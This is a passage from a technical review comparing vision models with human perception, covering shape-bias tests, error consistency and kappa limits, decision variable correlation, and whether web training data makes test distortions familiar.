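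| Mixed augmentation (one of eight recipes) | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network looks by far the most human-like on cue-conflict images, but on REFINED-BIAS it is the worst of the three at recognising shapes, and the network with the lowest shape bias is the best. Some older networks also rank differently on the two tests. AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 (26% versus 11%) but a lower shape sensitivity (0.36 versus 0.55). BagNets, which process only small patches, come last on both tests.

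I think the separate sensitivities are a clear improvement, but the new preference score is harder to interpret. No picture in REFINED-BIAS contains conflicting cues, so the score compares two abilities and doesn't show which cue a model would follow if the two conflicted. The abilities are also measured on different classes, so the score depends partly on whether classes such as hourglasses are easier to recognise than classes such as strawberries. When the team used less distinctive classes, most of the expected differences between training methods were no longer significant.

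The validation is also a little circular. Kim and colleagues decided in advance which training methods ought to increase shape preference, then favoured the benchmark whose results matched. For example, they expected adversarial training to have no effect, but a good benchmark should help to test that.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues tested whether models can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. They used visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model therefore can't tell the two pictures apart just by checking which pieces are present.

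A diffusion model generates each pair. At every step it makes two predictions, one for a wolf with the pieces in their original order and one for an elephant with the pieces rearranged. The program moves the pieces of the second prediction back to their original places, then combines the two predictions. Gradually, the same pieces come to form a wolf in the original order and an elephant when rearranged.

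The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it labels both animals correctly. A model that guesses at random would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A model that relies only on which pieces are present would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same label.

| Model | Configural shape score |
|---|---|
| BagNets (three versions) | 1% to 6% |
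| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 24% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 78% |

The top models were all vision transformers trained either on pictures without labels (DINOv2) or on pictures with text (EVA-CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2), and the best of them came close to human performance. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, longer than in the model-vs-human benchmark. With only 72 pairs, one pair changes a model's score by 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

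The SigLIP model and the ViT-B/16 trained with labels have the same basic architecture and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (75% and 76%), but SigLIP scores more than three times as high on the anagrams.

Across the 86 models, the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, again corrected for accuracy, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The two measures diverged most clearly in networks trained to have a high shape bias. Training on stylized pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but improved performance on the anagrams little or not at all. These methods seem to reduce a network's use of texture without teaching it much about how parts fit together.

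The configural shape score also predicted some other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For a test of whether models rely on the object more than on the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32.

One weakness is that the anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background. Models trained on web pictures have probably seen many paintings, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so some of the gap may come from familiarity with the style. The scoring also exaggerates the difference, because a model has to get both pictures in a pair right. If its successes on the two pictures were independent, a score of 17% would mean it got 41% of individual pictures right, and a score of 78% would mean it got 88% right.

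However, Doshi and colleagues have some evidence that style isn't the whole explanation. They compared the models' internal representations of different pictures. In ResNet-50, the representations of two pictures made from the same pieces stayed more similar than those of other pairs through the last layer, even though the pictures showed different animals. In EVA-CLIP, sharing the same pieces no longer made a difference by the last layer, and pictures of the same animal had the most similar representations.

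They also restricted which parts of a picture DINOv2 could combine. The score dropped sharply when each patch could exchange information only with its close neighbours in the middle layers. Limiting the exchange to distant patches had almost no effect. DINOv2 therefore seems to solve the anagrams by relating distant parts of the picture, as a test of overall shape should require.

### Removing one cue at a time

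Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, directly measured how much people and models depend on shape, texture and colour. They took 800 ordinary pictures from 16 classes, weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy people and models lost. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that keeps strong edges. To weaken shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

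Twenty people took part and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, as in the earlier experiments. They chose from a list of class names instead of icons. Burgert and colleagues suspected that the icons in the original study, which are essentially silhouettes, had made people more likely to choose by shape.

The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept:

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
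|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture, but 72% when they shuffled the picture on the finer grid. They concluded that such networks are not inherently biased towards texture and mostly rely on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. The large loss from shuffling is hard to explain if ResNet-50 recognises objects by texture alone, because each square is about 37 pixels wide and a patch of fur should still look like fur after it moves.

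But the experiment didn't suppress shape and texture equally. By the team's measurements, a filter almost identical to the one used here left about half of a picture's fine detail, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its edge structure. A stronger texture filter would probably have reduced ResNet-50's performance more. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet, which could impair a network's performance whatever cue it normally uses.

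Comparing people and models on the same change is safer. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%. So the network still depends on texture more than people do, even if it depends on local shape more than on texture. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, though the paper does show that "texture-biased" is an incomplete description of these networks.

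The disagreement is also partly about what "shape" means. An eye surrounded by fur is a local shape in Burgert and colleagues' terms, but style transfer can copy it into a cue-conflict image as part of the "texture". Kim and colleagues found that networks' success with the shape cue in cue-conflict images tracked their success on edge drawings much more closely than their success on silhouettes. The standard test may therefore measure sensitivity to local contours more than to the outline of a whole object.

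The newer tests don't always agree with one another either. When Kim and colleagues applied the cue-removal test to their own set of ResNet-50s, networks trained to use shape appeared to shift towards texture. Until someone explains that result, it seems unwise to treat any one of these tests as a replacement for the others.

### How much of the rise with data scale survives

A loss of accuracy doesn't explain why shape bias rises with data scale. Gavrikov and colleagues report how often each model's answer matched either the shape or the texture. Multiplying that rate by the model's shape bias gives the share of all cue-conflict images on which its answer matched the shape. The table also includes figures from earlier studies for ViT-22B and for people.

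| Observer | Training images | Shape bias | Shape named, out of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 22% | 15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 45% | 29% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 400 million | 20% | 15% |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 61% | 51% |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion | 87% | 69% |
| People | – | 96% | 78% |

The largest models name more shapes. The share of shapes named rises from 15% for ResNet-50 to 69% for ViT-22B, which closes about 85% of the gap with humans. But the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which also gained little robustness from its extra data, names no more shapes than the standard ResNet-50.

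The anagrams also support the view that some models trained on large datasets are better at recognising shape. DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, did well. However, Doshi and colleagues also tested BiT networks and a ResNet-50 trained on about a billion images, and none of these was among the top models. The amount of data therefore can't be the only factor, and the training objective or the architecture may matter more.

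Better training, without extra pictures, achieved much of the same improvement on the cue-removal test. The modern recipe raised the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, closing about 70% of the gap to people. CLIP closed nearly all of that gap. On REFINED-BIAS, mixed augmentation also raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.85 using only ImageNet.

There is good evidence that some large transformers recognise shapes much better than a standard ResNet-50, but much weaker evidence that this is due to the number of training images. None of the newer tests varied the number of images while keeping everything else fixed. They also didn't include ViT-22B, so its shape bias of 87%, the most impressive result for data scale, still comes only from the original cue-conflict images.

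## How much of the low error consistency the metric itself produces

The 384-pixel ViT-22B has an error consistency of 0.26 with people, who reach 0.43 with one another. Some of that difference could come from the metric rather than the model's vision. Kappa, the measure of error consistency, falls when two observers differ in accuracy, is noisy when they share only a few hundred pictures, and can change with the rule that turns a network's output into an answer.

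### The limit that unequal accuracies set

Suppose a model is right on a share p of the pictures, a person on a share q, and both on a share r. They are then both wrong on 1 − p − q + r, so they agree on 1 − p − q + 2r. Chance alone would make r equal to pq, which gives an expected agreement of 1 − p − q + 2pq. Putting both into the definition of kappa gives

kappa = 2(r − pq) ÷ (p + q − 2pq)

Wolff and colleagues use this form of kappa in their 2026 paper. (Their printed derivation drops the 2 before r, but the final formula is right.)

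Once the two accuracies are fixed, kappa depends only on r, and r can't exceed the lower accuracy. If the person is the less accurate of the two, the best possible case is a model that is right on every picture the person gets right. Then r = q, and

maximum kappa = 2q(1 − p) ÷ (p + q − 2pq)

For ViT-22B, p is 0.80 and q is 0.72, so the maximum is 0.288 ÷ 0.368, or about 0.78. The model's actual score is 0.26, a third of that, so the average difference in accuracy can't by itself explain the score.

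Accuracies can differ far more on a single kind of picture than on average. The table shows the same limit calculated from the average accuracies in the 2020 study of ImageNet-trained networks. It gives two values for silhouettes because the study's stated average for the networks is 54%, but their individual scores average about 45%.

| Image set | People | Networks | Maximum kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
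| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% or 45% | 0.56 or 0.43 |
| Cue-conflict images | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edge drawings | 87% | 23% | 0.09 |

ResNet-50's error consistency on cue-conflict images is only 0.068, but this is more than half of the maximum a typical network could have reached. At these accuracies, it means that the person is right on about 91% of the pictures the network gets right, compared with 78% by chance. The near-zero values for cue-conflict images and edge drawings are therefore largely a product of the metric. They also show that the networks fail on many pictures that people recognise, which was already clear from the accuracies.

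The benchmark's score is an average over 46 conditions, each of which is one distortion at one strength. The limit applies in every condition, so the real maximum for ViT-22B's average score is probably somewhat below 0.78. Leaving out the conditions with a large mismatch would be a poor remedy, because each model would then be scored on different pictures and the scores would not be comparable.

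#### Models with the same accuracy

Comparing models with the same accuracy shows more directly how much accuracy matters. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes, using the answers of the ten people from the original texture study. On these pictures, the people averaged 72% correct and had an error consistency of 0.489 with one another.

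A vision transformer trained with labels (ViT-B/16) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 76%, which allows an error consistency (kappa) with humans of up to about 0.89. The transformer's was 0.22 and GPT-5.5's was 0.51. Because the models were equally accurate, the accuracy limit can't explain a difference that large. However, the models also answered in different ways. GPT-5.5 named the object in words, while the researchers read the transformer's answer from its internal features.

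Of the 34 models that beat human accuracy, 30 had lower error consistency with people than people have with one another. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59) and three versions of GPT-5. This is a striking result for the newest models, but 80 pictures is a very small sample, and silhouettes are one of the few image sets on which accurate models already tended to make human-like errors.

Athreya and Malladi also point out that r − pq is the covariance between the two observers' successes, and they conclude that kappa can vary freely whatever the accuracy. But it can vary only within the limit above. For their silhouettes, the limit is high enough not to matter much, but for ImageNet networks on edge drawings, it is so low that kappa can hardly vary.

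### Kappa as a share of copied answers

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that kappa can be read as the share of pictures on which one observer copies another. Suppose one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the pictures and answers independently on the rest, with the same accuracy. The two always agree on the copied pictures and agree at the chance rate e on the others, so their observed agreement is c + (1 − c)e. Kappa is the observed agreement minus e, divided by 1 − e, which equals c.

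A human-to-human value of 0.43 therefore means that two people agree as often as they would if one copied 43% of the other's results and the rest were independent. This comparison makes the number easier to interpret, but it isn't meant to describe how people or models work.

When the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor:

kappa = c × 2q(1 − q) ÷ (p + q − 2pq)

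Here q is the accuracy of the person whose results the model copies. Dividing a model's error consistency by the factor removes the effect of accuracy and gives an estimate of the copied share. The table lists these estimates, calculated from the benchmark's average scores. They are rough because the formula strictly applies to one condition at a time.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency | Estimated copied share |
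|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 25% |
| Noisy Student | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15% |
| CLIP | 0.71 | 0.28 | 28% |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 384 pixels | 0.80 | 0.26 | 24% |
| People | 0.72 | 0.43 | 43% |

After the correction, ViT-22B's small lead over ResNet-50 disappears, and the average lead of 0.04 that models trained on more than ImageNet had in 2021 shrinks to about 0.01. Most of the apparent benefit of more data for error consistency could therefore come from higher accuracy on distorted pictures.

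Klein and colleagues warn that a model with superhuman accuracy may look less human-like simply because it is accurate, but their formula only partly supports this. If people are right more than half the time, as they usually are on the benchmark, the factor is above 1 for a model more accurate than they are, so kappa slightly overstates the copied share. However, high accuracy also limits how much a model can copy, because a model that makes few mistakes can't reproduce many of people's mistakes.

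The factor is 1 when people are right on half the pictures, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend designing experiments that compare models of different accuracy so that people get half the answers right.

### Confidence intervals

Early studies usually reported a model's error consistency as a single number, without indicating how much it might change with a different sample of pictures. Klein and colleagues estimate this by bootstrapping. They draw pictures at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, so some pictures appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate kappa on the new set and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

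In a simulation of two observers with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval around the estimate was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, roughly the size of the whole gap between people and models. Each condition in the benchmark has between 160 and 640 pictures, so a score for one condition is imprecise. Averaging over 46 conditions makes the final score much more stable.

Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and advise against going above 90%. If an observer makes very few errors, some resampled sets contain none. Kappa is 0 in those sets, which lowers the estimate.

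They then used their copying model in reverse to simulate observers with a chosen accuracy and error consistency. Researchers can use these simulations to work out how many pictures they need before running an experiment.

#### Which published differences survive

For the 52 models of 2021, Klein and colleagues repeated the benchmark's whole calculation 10,000 times on resampled pictures. The main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than any model agrees with people, still held. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

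The overall order is more stable than that may suggest. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. (The paper gives 88%, but tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch.) The top of the table therefore does differ from the bottom, but small differences may be noise. For example, the two ViT-L models with scores of 0.206 and 0.222 are three places apart, but the difference between them is weak evidence of the effect of more data.

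The Brain-Score ranking, which uses the same human data, has the same problem. CLIP came first again, but any other model in the top ten could have been second. Those models' original answers were not available, so Klein and colleagues simulated them, assuming plausible accuracies.

Requiring intervals not to overlap is a rather strict test of whether two models differ. All the models saw the same pictures, so a resample with many hard ones affects them all. Resampling the difference between two models would cancel some of that shared variation, as Athreya and Malladi note, and some neighbouring models might then turn out to differ.

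The method resamples pictures but not people, and only four people saw each of the twelve graded distortions. Among the ten people in the silhouette data, error consistency between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a different group of four might have given somewhat different scores for the same pictures.

### The best attainable score

Even a model with the ideal accuracy couldn't reach a kappa of 1 on the benchmark, because the people it has to match disagree with one another. Wolff and colleagues worked out the highest score any model could get by searching, in each condition, for the pattern of right and wrong answers that agrees best, on average, with each person's recorded answers.

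The formula for kappa makes this search easy. If the number of right answers is fixed, so is the denominator, and each picture adds its own fixed amount to the average kappa. The best pattern is then to be right on the pictures that add the most, which are broadly the ones that most people got right. Wolff and colleagues tried every possible number of right answers, kept the best result for each condition and averaged the results as the benchmark does. (They credit this part of the algebra to ChatGPT and say that they checked it carefully.)

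The highest attainable error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. Beyond that point, a model can become more accurate only by being right on more of the pictures that people tend to miss, so the highest attainable error consistency falls, approaching 0 as accuracy nears 100%. If p = 1, the model is right on everything the person gets right, so r = q and r − pq = 0.

A perfect classifier would thus get the same error consistency as one that guesses at random. No model can have both the highest possible accuracy and the most human-like errors, and a low kappa is weak evidence about the strategy of a model that rarely fails. No model tested so far is close to perfect accuracy, since even Noisy Student misclassifies 17% of the distorted images.

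#### Why the maximum exceeds human agreement

A model that makes only the typical mistakes could agree with people more than they agree with one another. Each person also makes some idiosyncratic mistakes, and agreement between two people is lowered by both sets, whereas agreement between the model and a person is lowered only by that person's.

Suppose there are ten pictures, five easy and five hard. Each of three people misses a different easy picture and gets a different hard one right, so everyone's accuracy is 50%. Any two people agree on six of the ten pictures, which gives a kappa of 0.2. A model that gets only the five easy pictures right agrees with each person on eight, which gives a kappa of 0.6.

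Wolff and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which one person is always right and another is always wrong. The example works for raw agreement but not for kappa, because kappa is 0 for every pair that includes either person.

The human-to-human figure of 0.43 is therefore a fair target for a model that is as erratic as a person, but a lenient one for a less erratic model. ViT-22B reaches 60% of that figure and 39% of the maximum. The maximum is probably too high a target, because Wolff and colleagues found the best pattern after seeing the human answers, including lucky guesses and slips that no model could predict. A realistic ceiling lies between 0.43 and the maximum.

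### Decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, argue that kappa mixes up too many things and propose decision variable correlation instead. They start from signal detection theory, in which an observer choosing between two options forms an internal score (the decision variable) and picks an option according to which side of a threshold the score falls on. Two observers may form very similar scores and still give different answers because they use different thresholds. Decision variable correlation compares the scores rather than the answers, which are all that kappa uses.

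Qian and colleagues estimated the scores from neural activity. Two macaques had looked at 3,200 pictures of objects from eight classes, such as boats, cars and chairs, while electrodes recorded from about 100 neurons in each animal. The neurons were in V4 and inferior temporal cortex, areas of the brain that help to recognise objects. For the networks, the team used the activity of the layer just before the output. The calculation then goes as follows:

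1. Take two classes, such as cars and boats, and reduce each observer's activity to 25 dimensions.
2. Find the direction in that space that best separates the two classes.
3. Measure how far each picture lies along that direction. This is its decision variable, and it indicates how car-like or boat-like the picture is for that observer.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the pictures of one class.
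5. Repeat for every class and every pair of classes, and average.

The team also split each set of neurons or network units in half to estimate the noise in the decision variables, then corrected for it.

| Compared with the monkeys | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on richer data | 0.24 |

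The richer-data group included six BiT models, Noisy Student, CLIP and five networks trained on hashtagged images. These networks agreed less with the animals than the ImageNet networks did. Among the 43 ImageNet networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also agreed less (r = −0.70), and the same trend held for a third monkey from another experiment.

#### The case against kappa

The 2021 study found that richer data had the opposite effect on agreement with people. Qian and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data may have scored better in that study because their accuracy on distorted pictures was closer to people's. They prove that if two accuracies differ by d, kappa can't exceed (1 − d)² ÷ (1 + d²), which is 0.80 for a difference of 0.1 but only 0.12 for a difference of 0.6. The rough correction with the copying model is also consistent with this explanation.

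Their other objection concerns the high agreement between networks. The benchmark averages the probabilities of an ImageNet network's finer classes to score each broad category. On edge drawings, they found that this averaging made the networks choose a few categories far too often. Networks that share this bias succeed and fail on many of the same pictures, which raises the kappa between them.

When the team instead trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features, accuracy rose, the bias towards certain categories shrank and the networks agreed with one another much less. The averaging rule may therefore explain much of the finding that networks agree more than people do. However, the bias is still part of how a network behaves. Training a new classifier shows what information the network's features contain, but it does not test the original network's answers.

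#### How far the monkey results go

The fall from 0.29 to 0.24 is small, and the richer-data networks also differ from the others in architecture and training. The data come from very few animals and neurons, and the monkeys viewed the pictures without classifying them. The pictures were fairly simple. A classifier that used only the raw pixels separated pairs of classes with 70% accuracy, and the pixels alone had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 with the monkeys. Qian and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to people.

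Still, the study is a useful check on kappa, because the team calculated both measures on the same monkey data with the same kind of simple classifier for every observer. Kappa averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys and 0.22 between the two monkeys, so the networks' agreement with the monkeys was 59% of the monkeys' agreement with each other. With decision variable correlation, the figure for the ImageNet networks was 51%. The gap is therefore at least as large under a measure that ignores thresholds and corrects for noise.

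### Which part of the gap is behaviour

For large models, most of the gap between model-human and human-human error consistency seems to come from differences in behaviour, not from the metric. CLIP's average accuracy is almost the same as people's, yet its error consistency with them is only 0.28. Correcting for accuracy narrows the gap for ResNet-50 from 0.22 to about 0.18 and slightly widens it for ViT-22B, from 0.17 to 0.19. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, because it remains when Klein and colleagues resample the pictures.

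Scores are in a similar range on newer images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark designed for models trained on web data, reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45. Only one person classified each image, so there is no human-to-human score to compare with 0.45.

The metric matters much more for comparisons between models. It accounts for most of the near-zero agreement of early networks on cue-conflict images and edge drawings, and perhaps for most of the improvement that came with larger datasets. These estimates use average accuracies, which hide large mismatches in individual conditions, so they probably understate the metric's effect. Correcting each of the 46 conditions separately would give a more reliable estimate, and the human data needed are already public.

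## Whether the test images are still unfamiliar to models trained on web data

Out-of-distribution accuracy is hard to interpret for models trained on web pictures, because the web has many sketches, paintings, black-and-white photographs and blurred snapshots. Such a model may recognise a sketched dog because it has seen many sketched dogs, so a higher score on sketches needn't mean it sees more like a human. Geirhos and colleagues describe their 17 image sets as designed to test models trained on ImageNet, and CLIP was not trained on ImageNet.

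If models trained on web data have already seen images like those in the tests, that weakens the claim that more data helps models handle new kinds of picture. It also makes accuracy comparisons with people hard to interpret when a model has had far more practice with a distortion than they have. But learning from drawings, cartoons and blurred pictures doesn't make a model less like a person, because people have seen a great many of them too.

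### Removing drawings and paintings from the training data

The most direct test is to remove pictures that resemble the test images from the training set and retrain the model. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet.

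Their main test set was ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of ImageNet's classes. For each drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the drawing than that one. This removed 8.3 million pictures.

A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining pictures classified 44.8% of the drawings correctly, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on the full set. Based on the trend for ImageNet-trained models, a model equally good at ordinary photographs would classify only about 14% of the drawings correctly. Close matches therefore seemed to explain little of CLIP's advantage.

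However, this method removes only drawings that resemble a test picture in both content and style. If the test picture is a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. A model could learn from those what drawings look like in general and combine that with what it learned from photographs of dogs to recognize the sketch. The team acknowledged this possibility.

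Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style instead (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into natural pictures, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures) and ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels, used them to sort the 200 million pictures, and kept only the high-confidence results, which were 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web pictures, at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the strictest pruning in the 2023 study, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

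The team trained the same small CLIP model on different sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on several collections of photographs and renditions, which they had also cleaned of pictures in the wrong style:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
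| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The natural-only set also lacks the ambiguous pictures, but their absence isn't needed to explain the fall, because putting back the renditions alone restores the accuracy (last row).

The team repeated the comparison at five sizes, from 4 million to 57 million pictures. At every size, the natural-only model had about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most of the rendition sets. More photographs helped somewhat, since a model trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Because the architecture and training method stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence so far that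 the content of a large dataset matters more than its size.

#### What this implies for the 2021 benchmark

The sketches in the model-vs-human benchmark come from ImageNet-Sketch, so the result applies directly to one of the benchmark's 17 sets. Much of CLIP's accuracy on those sketches probably comes from training on drawings. That training may also explain why its errors on them are relatively human-like, though this is less certain. Stylized pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes also look like renditions, so exposure to renditions in training could explain much of the improvement on those sets too.

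The experiment tells us much less about the twelve graded distortions, such as blur, noise and low contrast. The team counted blurred or grainy photographs as natural if they still had their texture, so the filtered training set contains many of them. Measuring the effect of exposure to blur would require filtering out blurred images.

Size is another limitation. The team expects the result to hold for larger datasets, and the ratio stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which supports this. But the original CLIP learned from seven times as many pictures as the largest model in the study, and ViT-22B from about 70 times as many. A much larger model might also learn more from photographs alone.

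Both studies measured accuracy, not shape bias or agreement with people. The 2024 team has released its trained models, so it should take relatively little compute to run the natural-only and random-selection versions on the model-vs-human benchmark. If the two had similar error consistency with people, drawings in the training data would probably not be the reason for CLIP's more human-like errors.

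### New distortions that web data should not contain

Another approach is to leave the training data unchanged and invent new distortions. *LAION-C* applies six of these, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Each row may have a different best person and best model.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
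|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (small photographs of matching colour replace the tiles of the picture) | 51% | 58% | 54% | 28% |
| Glitched (regions shift sideways and the colours no longer line up) | 71% | 79% | 78% | 21% |
| Vertical lines (short bent lines replace the original picture) | 44% | 55% | 58% | 19% |
| Luminance checkerboard (alternate squares become brighter or darker) | 53% | 63% | 99% | 23% |
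| Geometric shapes (overlapping shapes cover the picture) | 34% | 40% | 81% | 21% |
| Stickers (patches from other photographs cover the picture) | 29% | 36% | 53% | 7% |

The team gives three reasons to think these pictures are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C, an older benchmark of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. A search of LAION easily turned up pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. Models also do much worse on the new distortions. Finally, the team calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures as a neural network represents them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new pictures and 40 for ImageNet-C.

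None of this proves that the distortions are absent from web data. Pictures can be difficult without being unfamiliar, and two collections can be far apart overall even if one contains some pictures like those in the other. LAION probably contains some photo mosaics and glitch effects, since both are established styles of digital art, but they must be far rarer than blur.

#### Accuracy of people and models

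Nineteen people each classified 600 pictures in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 experiments, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They had time to look around each picture, so a short exposure can't explain their mistakes.

The human participants averaged 47% accuracy, or 55% counting only the best person for each distortion. Two EVA vision transformers scored highest, at 68% and 67%. Two transformers first trained as CLIP models scored 58% and 57%, and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54% and 50%. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 20%.

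So large models can match or beat people on distortions that are rare in their training data, and exposure can't explain all of their robustness. The models' lead over people comes mostly from the checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best models and the best people did about equally well, though people beat every model on vertical lines at the strongest setting.

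The amount of training data doesn't explain the ranking well. The top EVA model was first trained on about 30 million images, while the larger of the two CLIP-trained transformers that scored 57% was trained on 2 billion. A smaller transformer trained on 14 million images scored 47%, the same as the average person, and another of similar size trained on 2 billion scored 36%. These models also differ in resolution, patch size and training objective, so the comparison doesn't show that the amount of data is unimportant.

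Familiarity can also come from the training method. EVA was trained by masked image modelling, in which a model learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Geometric shapes and stickers hide between 62% and 93% of the object, so EVA may have trained on a similar task, which the team suggests as a possible reason for its success. But BEiT v2, which was also trained on partly hidden pictures, had mixed results. Its larger version scored 44% on stickers, better than the best person, and only 12% on geometric shapes, worse than the ResNet-50.

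The team also tested the effect of direct exposure by fine-tuning one of the CLIP-trained transformers on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. (The paper's breakdown by distortion strength implies 52% and 86%.) A model can therefore far exceed human accuracy on a distortion after training on it, so we can learn little from high scores on blur or noise when a model may have seen a lot of both.

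#### Error consistency without a human reference

A figure caption gives the range for error consistency as 0.15 to 0.45, while the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Both ranges describe agreement between models and people. Agreement between people couldn't be measured because each person saw a different set of pictures, so a score of 0.45 could be close to the human level or well below it.

The team notes that the range is similar to the one found in 2021 and concludes that models have not become more human-like. That may be right, but these data can't establish it because the pictures and viewing times differ from those used in 2021, and the human-to-human figure could differ too.

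How kappa is calculated could also matter. The paper describes comparing each model with a single list of human answers. If that list mixes easy and hard versions of a distortion, kappa can be high even when a model and a person fail on unrelated pictures. Suppose both are right on 90% of the weakly distorted pictures and 10% of the strongly distorted ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. They agree on 82% of pictures at each strength, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 at both strengths. But if one calculation combines equal numbers of weakly and strongly distorted pictures, each observer's accuracy is 50%, the expected agreement is also 50%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. The 2021 benchmark avoids this by calculating kappa separately at each strength.

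Showing some of the same pictures to several people would provide the missing human reference.

### Ordering pictures by how hard people find them

It is hard to say what would count as an unfamiliar picture for a person, because nobody has a record of everything that a person has seen. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to order test pictures by human difficulty instead. They used 14 of the 17 sets in the model-vs-human benchmark and scored each distortion at each strength as follows:

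difficulty score = (mean log-odds on altered pictures − mean log-odds on unaltered pictures) ÷ standard deviation of log-odds on unaltered pictures

The log-odds of an accuracy a are ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which spreads out accuracies that bunch together near 100%. On unaltered pictures, people's log-odds averaged 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone scored 50% on some distortion, their log-odds would be 0 and the difficulty score would be (0 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28, or about −7.6. A more negative score means a harder condition.

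The team fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores, which divided them into four groups. They then compared 31 models with people in the two middle groups. They averaged error consistency with a second measure, how often two observers give the same wrong answer on pictures they both get wrong. They divided this average by the value for pairs of people to get each model's final score.

| Difficulty band | Human performance | Model families with the most human-like errors |
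|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as good as on unaltered pictures | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far | Much worse | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
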